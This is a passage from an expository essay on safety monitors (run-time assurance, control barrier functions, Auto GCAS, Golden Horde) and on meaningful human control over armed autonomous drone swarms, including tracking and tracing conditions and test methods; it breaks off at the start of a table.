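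A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to the other. If it hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, and the main controller steers the drone towards the fence again, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. A barrier filter instead chooses the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed, so a drone that approaches a fence too fast slows down gradually. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, formulated this choice as a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

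### A geofence at 30 metres per second

A geofence is a boundary in software that a vehicle must not cross. Imagine a drone flying straight at one at 30 m/s. Its brakes take effect half a second after the monitor acts, and it then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 5} = 15 + 90 = 105 \text{ metres}$$

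where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate. The monitor must therefore act at least 105 metres inside the fence. At half the speed the figure is only 30 metres, so a drone that needs to search near the edge can do so by slowing down.

For a drone at distance $d$ from the fence, a suitable barrier function is the distance minus the stopping distance:

$$h = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

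At 200 metres from the fence, $h$ is 95. A drone that holds its speed loses 30 metres of margin every second. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the condition allows this until $h$ falls to 30, at 135 metres from the fence, when the filter begins to slow the drone. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the filter starts earlier, at 165 metres, and brakes more gently. A Simplex monitor that brakes as hard as possible could start as late as 105 metres.

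All this assumes that the drone's position is accurate. If it could be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor has to act at 155 metres. If a jammer blocks satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the error can keep growing. The table uses the valley from the earlier example, a square 2 kilometres on each side, and assumes that the possible error grows by a metre every second.

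| Time since jamming began | Possible position error | Distance from the fence at which the monitor must act | Share of the valley where the drone can fly at full speed in any direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 m | 105 m | 80% |
| 1 minute | 60 m | 165 m | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 300 m | 405 m | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 600 m | 705 m | 9% |
| 15 minutes | 900 m | 1,005 m | None |

A commander could keep the valley open by assuming a smaller error than the real one, but the fence would then be unreliable.

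Wind gusts and inaccurate models of the drone cause similar problems. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) showed that under disturbances a barrier function guarantees only that the vehicle stays within a somewhat larger area than the intended safe set. Engineers can allow for this by setting the software's boundary inside the one the commander ordered, if they know how large the disturbances can get.

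### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The best military evidence for run-time assurance comes from an aircraft whose main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

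Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground. On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull. Engineers can check a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training, although a computer could calculate a better escape for each situation.

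The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. The order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out when a recovery would feel like a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

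*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page mentions the system's move to the F-35 in 2019, so the count is from that year or later and may well be out of date. Technicians at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico were still servicing the F-16 version in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

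These are real rescues, but avoiding the ground suits the method unusually well. The ground does not move, is mapped, and is not an opponent trying to deceive the aircraft, and pulling up is almost always the right response. A monitor for an armed swarm has none of these advantages.

### A learned pilot with a human backup

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified to imitate other aircraft and to let experimental software fly it. Four teams supplied learned controllers for it in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the software had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations.

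An earlier stage of the programme had shown why learned controllers need limits. In simulation, AI agents beat human pilots five times out of five, but *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reported that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Live flights began in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

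AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers could hardly have re-verified that much code from scratch between flights, so an independent backup was probably essential to working at that pace.

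What the flights show about uncrewed aircraft is less clear. The safety pilots acted as both monitor and simple controller, and they had years of training in recognising a manoeuvre that was about to go wrong. They also had little time to react, because the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The Air Force has not released the outcome of the dogfights, so outsiders can tell that the AI flew safely for two weeks but not whether it fought well.

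### Golden Horde and the fail-safe target

A bomb can't carry a safety pilot or stop once an aircraft has dropped it. The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme modified small guided bombs to communicate and share out targets among themselves. The bombs chose from a fixed set of "plays", group behaviours that the software enables under preset conditions, rather than inventing tactics. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* reported that the system could not violate the rules of engagement that planners had defined.

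In the first test, an F-16 dropped two of the bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Janes dates the test to 15 December 2020, while DVIDS's *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, an official military account, gives 13 December. According to AFRL, the bombs established contact with each other and detected a satellite-navigation jammer. They checked the jammer against the preloaded rules, found that it was not the highest-priority target, and identified the two that were. But someone had loaded the weapons' software improperly, so the commands to redirect the bombs never reached their navigation systems. Both bombs hit a "fail-safe target location" instead.

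AFRL called the mission an important step, and in one respect the failure was more informative than a success. The collaborative software, which one might expect to be the risky part, apparently worked, and the fault lay in an ordinary connection between that software and the navigation system. The fallback also seems to have worked without needing a monitor to detect the fault, because bombs that received no new coordinates could continue to the location they already had. This makes such a default more robust than a backup that has to be switched on.

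Diverting a falling bomb is safe only if it explodes where it will hurt nobody. Planners can easily find such a place on a test range. In a populated valley, there may be none that the bomb can still reach, and a place that was empty at take-off may be occupied an hour later.

Later tests went better. AFRL (2021) reported success with four bombs on 19 February 2021. It also reported that a final test on 25 May, with six bombs from two F-16s, met all three objectives.

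### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force is testing jet-powered drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, that are meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. When one of them, the YFQ-44A, began flight tests in October 2025, its maker, Anduril, emphasised that it flew semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 pilot controlled one from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November 2026, several of the drones flew in formation and carried out tactics for attacking aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that they used Hivemind, software from Shield AI, one of the companies that had supplied controllers for the X-62A.

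Little seems to be public about what monitors these drones carry. They need good ones, because a pilot in another aircraft is a much weaker backup than a safety pilot on board. That pilot is busy flying a fighter and can only command the drone over a radio link. The Air Force also wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, whereas Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes an evaluation with four of them as the largest so far.

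### Deceived sensors

Jamming makes a drone's position uncertain, and a monitor can allow for uncertainty that it can estimate. False navigation signals are worse. Suppose an enemy makes the drone's calculated position 200 metres further inside the fence than its true position. The monitor brakes when the calculated distance to the fence is 105 metres, but by then the drone is already 95 metres outside, and it stops 200 metres outside. The monitor calculates correctly from the false position, and the calculated $h$ never falls below zero.

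Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that a controller could observe the state of the system it controls, which is reasonable for a factory. For aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues recommend extra monitors that check whether sensor data are fresh and within a plausible range. These monitors catch broken sensors more reliably than hostile signals, because an enemy who shifts the reported position by a metre every second may never produce an implausible reading.

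Deciding what should happen when a check fails is also difficult. Auto GCAS stops intervening, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible when a pilot is still flying, but turning the monitor off on a drone would leave it with only the unverified controller flying it.

### No safe fallback in combat

Run-time assurance also requires a safe manoeuvre that the system can fall back on. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a helicopter-like drone can land or come to rest, and that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle on a path known to be clear. Both work well in peacetime, but a drone that hovers or circles predictably over a battlefield is easy to shoot down.

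Weapon release is a more promising place for a monitor. A drone can hold its fire without manoeuvring, and doing so usually harms no civilian. For the armed search drones, a monitor that blocks every release outside the permitted area or time, or after the third engagement, would be simple and useful. Air defences cannot always safely hold their fire, though, and once a munition is in flight, the only fallback is to redirect or destroy it, if its designers made that possible.

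### Limits that nobody can measure

A drone must be able to calculate the value of a barrier function from its sensor data, and engineers must be able to predict how each action will change that value. For a limit on target type, an engineer could define $h$ as a classifier's score for "tank" minus a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the object is a tank. Engineers also have no equation for how the drone's movements will change the score, like the one they have for how braking changes distance.

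Nobody knows how to write $h$ for excessive harm to civilians. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Run-time assurance makes the problem more visible, because the monitor will not enforce a limit that nobody has specified as a number.

### Monitors that conflict

Even well-specified limits can be impossible to satisfy together. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may save the aircraft by flying it through the fence. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. In *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions*, Usevitch, Garg and Panagou (2020) set out conditions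 under which a vehicle can find an action that keeps it in several safe sets at once. If no such action exists, the software has to break one of the limits, and people should decide in advance which one.

Conflicts are harder to foresee when they involve several vehicles. Take two of the drones from the geofence example, both flying at 30 m/s towards the fence in single file, 40 metres apart. Each has a monitor for the fence and another that must keep drones at least 30 metres apart. The first drone begins to brake and has 90 metres left, so it must stop within 90 metres. The second reacts half a second later and needs 105 metres to stop. For the two to end up 30 metres apart, the first drone must take at least 95 metres to stop:

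$$40 + 95 - 105 = 30$$

A drone cannot obey both a fence monitor that requires it to stop within 90 metres and a separation monitor that requires it to take at least 95. Testing the fence monitor with a single drone would not reveal this conflict, nor would testing the separation monitor in open sky.

Two drones could avoid this by flying at least 45 metres apart, or one could climb or turn aside. In a dense swarm, however, other drones may already be above or beside it, and their monitors will react to the manoeuvre. Such interactions between the safety devices are themselves emergent behaviour. In a crowd like the one over the farmhouse, drones might spend most of their time avoiding one another, as the robots in the simulated cloakroom did.

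Barrier functions can keep many robots from colliding under good conditions. The Robotarium, a university laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets strangers submit code over the internet to control a swarm of small wheeled robots. The staff do not try to verify the code, because barrier functions prevent collisions. But the arena measures only 12 by 14 feet, and a motion-capture system tracks every robot in real time. The barrier functions also rely on a simple model in which a robot can change its speed instantly. Drones in a valley have to estimate one another's positions over radio links that an enemy may be jamming, and they need many metres to stop.

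A monitor for the whole swarm could catch problems that no single drone can detect, such as the mission violation that Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues simulated. Hobbs and colleagues describe a layered design in which the lowest monitor keeps an aircraft stable and the highest checks how the mission's tasks are allocated. For the search drones, the highest layer could enforce a limit of three drones over any one object. But it would need up-to-date reports from all twelve, and if it ran on a single drone, that drone would be an obvious target for the enemy. If every drone ran its own copy, a broken link could leave the copies with different counts. Six drones, three on each side of a hill, might then circle the same farmhouse while each group's monitors counted only three and reported no violation.

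## Making a system responsive to human moral reasons

A geofence stops a drone at a line on a map, whatever the reason for the line. Suppose a commander draws the line to keep an armed swarm away from a village, but the villagers then flee and camp inside the permitted area. The geofence would still keep the swarm out of the empty village, but it wouldn't keep the swarm away from the villagers. The tracking condition for meaningful human control requires a system's behaviour to change in a case like this.

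Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the final effect. Somebody must also be able to demonstrate and verify that the system does so. The paper pairs this condition with the tracing condition, and Umbrello's 2021 argument relies on both.

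### Where the condition comes from

The idea comes from a theory of human moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. In their theory, someone is morally responsible for an action only if the process, or "mechanism", that produced it was the person's own and was reasons-responsive, meaning that it would have led to a different action if there had been different and sufficient reasons. Suppose an agoraphobe sees somebody in the street who needs help, agrees that helping is right, and still cannot go outside. Blame seems unfair because the phobia would keep this person indoors almost regardless of the reasons for leaving. A neighbour who stays in out of laziness, but would have gone out for a good enough reason, is responsible for staying in.

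Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, splits the requirement in two. The mechanism must lead to recognition of the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and it must cause the person to act on reasons in some. The second condition is weak, which suits a theory of blame, because the people who deserve blame are those who could have acted well and didn't. It would be far too weak for a weapon, since a swarm that held its fire for one ambulance in ten would meet it.

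Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the condition stricter by borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. For example, a television viewer watches Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

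In a weapon, this means the system would register children at the target if and only if they were there. The system must track people's reasons as well as facts. If a ceasefire gives the commander a reason to stop, the attack has to stop even if nothing has changed at the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that sensors and learned classifiers work with probabilities, and leave others to decide how much reliability is enough.

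Good results alone do not prove that a system tracks human moral reasons. One image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies gave the right answers, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

### With and without a person in the loop

Tracking is a property of the whole system of people and machines, so putting an operator "in the loop" does not guarantee it. If an operator presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, the system responds only to the light, whatever is at the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also in the loop, but they had little information beyond the computer's classification.

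Tracking also does not require a person at the moment of attack. Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch and send weapons only where the weapons will behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. In their view, the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

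Changing a system's surroundings can help as much as improving the system. An automated car that handles cyclists badly might still track the relevant reasons on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Similarly, a commander might send a swarm only over desert that contains nothing but enemy tanks. Tight operating limits reduce expected errors, but a better argument for them is that the reasons the swarm cannot respond to should rarely arise within those limits. This argument no longer holds if villagers move into the area.

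### Immediate intentions, plans and laws

People usually have several reasons for one action. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places these reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal, the plan to get home safely is more distal, and traffic law is more distal still. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and to come earlier, and they affect behaviour through the proximal ones.

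For the search drones, an operator's wish to send one to look at a barn is proximal. The commander's plan to clear the valley of armour before dark is more distal, and the law protecting civilians is more distal still. Only the order on the scale matters, not the delay in seconds. A rover on Mars can respond faithfully to a controller's intention to avoid a crater even though the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

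A machine can respond to a person's proximal reasons but fail to respond to distal ones. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had not recognised, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But it could not act on his intention to arrive alive, because neither he nor the sensors had noticed the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. The collision-avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot is a military example, because it overrode the pilot's last inputs to do what the pilot wanted.

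When reasons conflict, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that engineers could program:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In an example of the rules, an imaginary driver, John, passes a crash late at night and would rather not stop. His car disables the pedals and steering, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to get home.

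The rules work well for some conflicts that arise in military use. If an operator orders an attack on an ambulance, the order conflicts with the law and the swarm should not carry it out. But suppose the operator notices children near a tank and sends "hold fire". This order conflicts with a more distal reason, the commander's plan to clear the valley. The law supports the operator, but the software can take that into account only if it has detected the children, in which case it should already have held fire. If it has missed them, it detects only the conflict between the order and the plan, and by the first rule it keeps attacking. A military version would therefore need an exception under which an order to stop always takes effect. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave room for this because they offer the rules as one possible policy among several.

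### Changing one fact at a time

The tracking condition concerns what a system would do if circumstances were different, which suggests a test. Engineers run a scene, record what the system does, then change only one morally relevant fact and run the scene again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of children at a target has this form, and it extends easily to the armed swarm.

In the starting scene, an enemy tank stands beside the valley road with its crew inside and nobody else nearby. The tank is within every operating limit, four drones have confirmed it, and the swarm releases a munition.

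| The one change | What the swarm should do | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ambulance stops beside the tank | Hold fire, at least until the ambulance leaves | The classifier still scores the tank at 0.93, so the release goes ahead |
| The crew climb out with raised hands | Spare the crew, and not hit the tank while they are next to it | The tank still satisfies every limit |
| The commander accepts a ceasefire | Stop all attacks | A hill blocks the order to three drones |
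| Snow covers the field behind the tank | Attack as before | The classifier learned to recognise tanks against bare earth |

The last row matters because a swarm that never fired at anything would pass the first three. The swarm's behaviour has to change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant one changes.

Somebody has to fill in the middle column before the runs begin, and this takes moral and legal judgement. An ambulance two kilometres away should make no difference, but at 100 metres the right answer depends on the munition, where the ambulance is heading and how much the tank matters. If the lawyers and commanders disagree about that answer, the runs can't resolve the disagreement.

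The timing of the change also needs to vary. If the munition takes 30 seconds to arrive and the ambulance appears 10 seconds after release, only a munition that someone can redirect or disarm in flight will pass.

A pass shows that the ambulance's arrival changed the swarm's behaviour, but not which feature of the arrival mattered. The ambulance added a red cross, white paint, a warm engine and a second vehicle to the scene. Perhaps the two vehicles merged into one shape on the camera and the score for "tank" fell below the threshold. Testers could check this by replacing the ambulance with a second tank. If the swarm still holds fire, it was not responding to the ambulance. They could then try an ambulance with mud covering its cross. Each variation rules out one wrong explanation, but there is no complete list of possible wrong explanations.

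The swarm might also pass because the operator noticed the ambulance and intervened. That still counts as a pass, since tracking is a property of the whole system, including the operator, but the result holds only while the radio works and the operator is paying attention. Testers should repeat the run with the radio link down, and again with the operator busy elsewhere. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because one clear failure shows that the system does not reliably track that reason in those conditions.

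### Four design properties

Testing comes after design, and the tracking condition alone gives an engineer little idea of what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties meant to guide design and illustrates them with automated cars and AI-based hiring.

A system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, which specifies the situations where it ought to operate as well as those where it can. For example, the swarm's cameras can work over the valley in clear daylight, but if a column of refugees is on the road, perhaps the swarm ought not to operate there. Designers would identify the relevant moral reasons through interviews, workshops and past cases, then build in constraints such as geofences. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral constraints are probably the hardest to enforce. They expect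 the domain's boundaries to stay blurred, and want people rather than software to decide when to depart from it.

People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. Otherwise a driver and a car can each act as if the other were in control, and nobody steers. The operator who read twelve reports of one hot roof as twelve confirmations had a similar mismatch with the swarm. Designers must also decide how detailed these representations should be. A car might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it might also need their age and intentions. For a weapon, this choice determines which reasons the machine can track, since a drone that represents people only as positions cannot distinguish a surrendering soldier from an advancing one.

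The next property is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. An operator who may veto any attack but sees the image only two seconds before weapon release has authority without the ability to use it. If the army also holds that operator responsible for the result, it makes the operator a scapegoat. This property is the easiest of the four to check, because engineers can measure how long an operator needs to understand an image and compare it with the time available.

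The last property, explicit links between a machine's actions and the people whose decisions led to them, mainly serves tracing.

The properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, so they are informed suggestions rather than tested results. They are mostly useful for finding gaps. The swarm could have all four properties and still attack an ambulance that its cameras had missed.

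### Setting and revising the goals

Moral reasons also change over the life of a system, or turn out to differ from what its designers wrote down. In 2019, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO addressed this with a military framework built around a feedback loop, in which people set an intelligent system's goals and revise them based on how it behaves. Elands and colleagues hold that humans must always control decisions about targets and about who lives and dies, but note that such control is sometimes difficult to achieve in military operations even now.

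A simple calculation shows why explicit goals are worth having. Suppose planners treat one wrongful attack as $w$ times as bad as destroying one tank is good. If the chance that an object really is a tank is $p$, an attack is worthwhile on this scale only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The swarm needs 95.2% confidence when $w$ is 20 and 98.0% when $w$ is 50. The formula can also be used to calculate $w$ from an existing threshold. If an engineer has set the threshold at 0.93, and the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold implies that a wrongful attack is only about 13 times as bad as destroying a tank is good. The engineer may never have intended that judgement, but once it is stated as a number, a commander or a parliament can object to it and change it.

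Some moral reasons, however, can't be treated as weights. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians no matter how many tanks an army could destroy in exchange, so weighted goals also need absolute limits. The loop is also slow, because a revision made after a strike on a farmhouse can only prevent later strikes like it. An army can avoid learning from real strikes only by running the loop in simulation first, and simulations omit some real conditions.

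### Measurements from driving

Researchers have begun to measure tracking in partly automated cars. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses interviews with 99 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance software. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and a feeling of safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The combined totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane are as follows.

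| The driver's feeling | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Part of this close match comes from the method. The researchers judged tracking from the drivers' own accounts, and a driver explaining why the car felt unsafe will naturally describe something unwanted. In one of the 13 exceptions in the first row, the driver felt safe despite sudden braking because he or she kept a foot near the pedal and could override it. The researchers counted this as a failure of tracking by the car, but it might count as a success under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, which includes the driver in the system.

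In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) used the same interviews to compare four safety features. Lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring met the expectations of both drivers and manufacturer in more than 80% of mentions. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were inconsistent. They prevented some crashes, but cars also braked for no reason and failed to react to debris on the road. The routine features did better than the emergency ones, which is discouraging for weapons, where the morally important moments are likely to be sudden and unusual.

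Interviews depend on memory, so for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. Each driver made one trip under manual control and eight with automation, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road. On every automated trip, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision unless the driver intervened.

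In half of the automated trips, the driver and the car steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other half, the driver took full control by turning the wheel hard enough, and control returned to the car afterwards. After each trip, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including one about whether the car had understood their intentions. George and colleagues based five of the statements on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed.

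The team predicted eight differences between the two ways of sharing control, and four appeared. With joint steering, drivers reacted sooner, needed less force, intervened more often and kept a longer time to collision. The team also predicted 15 links between instrument readings and how the drivers felt, but only one held. The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Chance alone would more often than not produce at least one result at the usual 5% level in 15 tests, but this one would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control.

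Most importantly, the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning of the steering can make people feel understood by a machine that does not respond to their intentions. A questionnaire can therefore show whether operators feel in control, but it is poor evidence of tracking. The sample was also small, young and from one university, and the team presents the results mainly as a trial of the method.

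It is unclear whether anyone has made comparable measurements on a weapon, and an army that had might well keep them secret. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) was still proposing a way forward, and *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful human control as mainly an academic idea without an agreed definition. The driving methods would transfer only in part. Suryana found that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, so a swarm's logs could probably do the same in an exercise with a staged ambulance. But drivers and other road users mostly share the aim of avoiding a crash, whereas the people using a weapon and the people it targets have opposing aims, and researchers will not be able to give the targets a questionnaire.

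### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control, because it responds to what the commander wants. They defend this conclusion by arguing that control is necessary for acceptable behaviour but not sufficient, and that in this case it is at least clear who is to blame.

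Veluwenkamp thinks they have confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A person who takes an umbrella because they mistakenly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, since a drug addict overcome by a craving is strongly motivated but has very little control.

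The farmhouse case shows why the difference matters. An operator who believes a tank is under the roof is motivated to attack it, and a swarm that obeys the operator is tracking that motive. But there is no tank, so no fact counts in favour of the attack, and on Veluwenkamp's reading tracking has failed. That seems the better result, and it fits the demand that a system track facts as well as wishes. It would also mean that the unlawful attack is no longer under meaningful human control, although the commander is still plainly to blame.

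Making a system responsive to moral reasons is difficult in practice because an engineer can look up a commander's orders but not what really counts in favour of an attack. The law of war and the rules of engagement are the best available substitutes, but states interpret them differently. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a system should track. Designers can at least record whose reasons they chose, so that others can challenge the choice.

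### Proxies for reasons

Software responds to pixels, coordinates and radio messages, and a critic might say none of these is a moral reason. A drone that holds fire when it detects a red cross does not understand why anyone should spare the wounded.

A similar objection is that recognising reasons takes more intelligence than machines have. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the condition applies to the whole system. A traffic light understands nothing, but engineers installed it for reasons, and traffic that obeys it responds to those reasons. The drone can likewise respond to a reason that its designers understood. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature without understanding heat.

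This reply succeeds as long as the proxy reliably indicates the reason. Mercury follows temperature because of physics, but a red cross indicates wounded people only because armies usually respect a convention. An enemy can paint the cross on an ammunition truck, and an ambulance crew under fire may have covered theirs. So the useful tests are those in which the proxy or the reason is present without the other, as with the husky in the snow. Some reasons, such as excessive harm to civilians, have no good proxy even in peaceful conditions. The critic is right about the machine in these cases, so a person in the system has to respond to those reasons instead.

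### Reasons that no single drone represents

In a swarm, even the proxy may not exist in any one machine. Suppose the commander wants civilians to be able to leave the valley. Each drone has a rule to keep 300 metres away from people on foot and to broadcast their positions so that its neighbours keep away too. As families walk out along the road, a corridor free of drones opens around them. If they take the river path instead, the corridor opens there. No drone has a map of the corridor or any instruction about escape, just as none has an instruction to cover the valley.

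This looks like tracking, because the swarm's behaviour changes with a morally relevant fact and the designers chose the rules for that purpose. The condition does not require any single component to represent the reason. A group can track a reason more reliably than its members do. If any drone that notices an ambulance can block a release, the swarm will miss fewer ambulances than a single drone would, as long as the drones do not all make the same mistakes.

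The opposite can also happen, because drones can take over the tasks of idle neighbours. If one drone detects the ambulance and holds its fire, a neighbour on the far side of the tank, which cannot detect the ambulance, may attack instead. Every drone would hold fire for any ambulance in view if tested alone, but the swarm still hits this one. Engineers would therefore have to run the one-fact test on the whole swarm, including its radio faults and task-swapping rules.

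They would also have to run it with the number of drones that the commander plans to send. Twelve drones might leave the families a corridor, while forty, crowded together and avoiding one another, might close it.

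## Tracing behaviour back to design decisions and responsible people

If forty drones do close the corridor and families die on the road, people will want to know who could have foreseen it. Under the tracing condition, such a person must exist before the drones take off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for that person anywhere in the system's history, from the designers and programmers to the commander who deploys it. At least one of them must meet both parts of the condition:

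1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects because of the role they occupy.

Philosophers use tracing to explain responsibility in cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead, although the driving would be just as bad.

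Tracing is harder when many people and partly intelligent machines contribute to the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check in advance that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and a pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a later crash. But pilots cannot inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people fails to do their job, responsibility may shift to them. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check unduly difficult.

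The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the armed swarm's programmers know that its cameras confuse warm roofs with engines, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept responsibility for every strike, but overestimate the cameras. They all mean no harm, but none of them meets the condition. The result is arguably a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. It is also dangerous, because the programmers know about the weakness but feel no need to act on it.

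The words "in a position to understand" could make the condition too easy to meet. A commander given a long manual and only a few hours to read it is, in a sense, in a position to understand the swarm. It would be more sensible to judge the condition by what the commander could have understood with the time, training and information actually available.

### The engineering record

Engineers use "traceability" differently, to mean a record that links each requirement to a design choice, the code that implements it, a test and the test's result. Developers build the record as they work because people later forget their reasons or change jobs. The invented entries below show what the record might contain for the armed drones.

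| Part of the record | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
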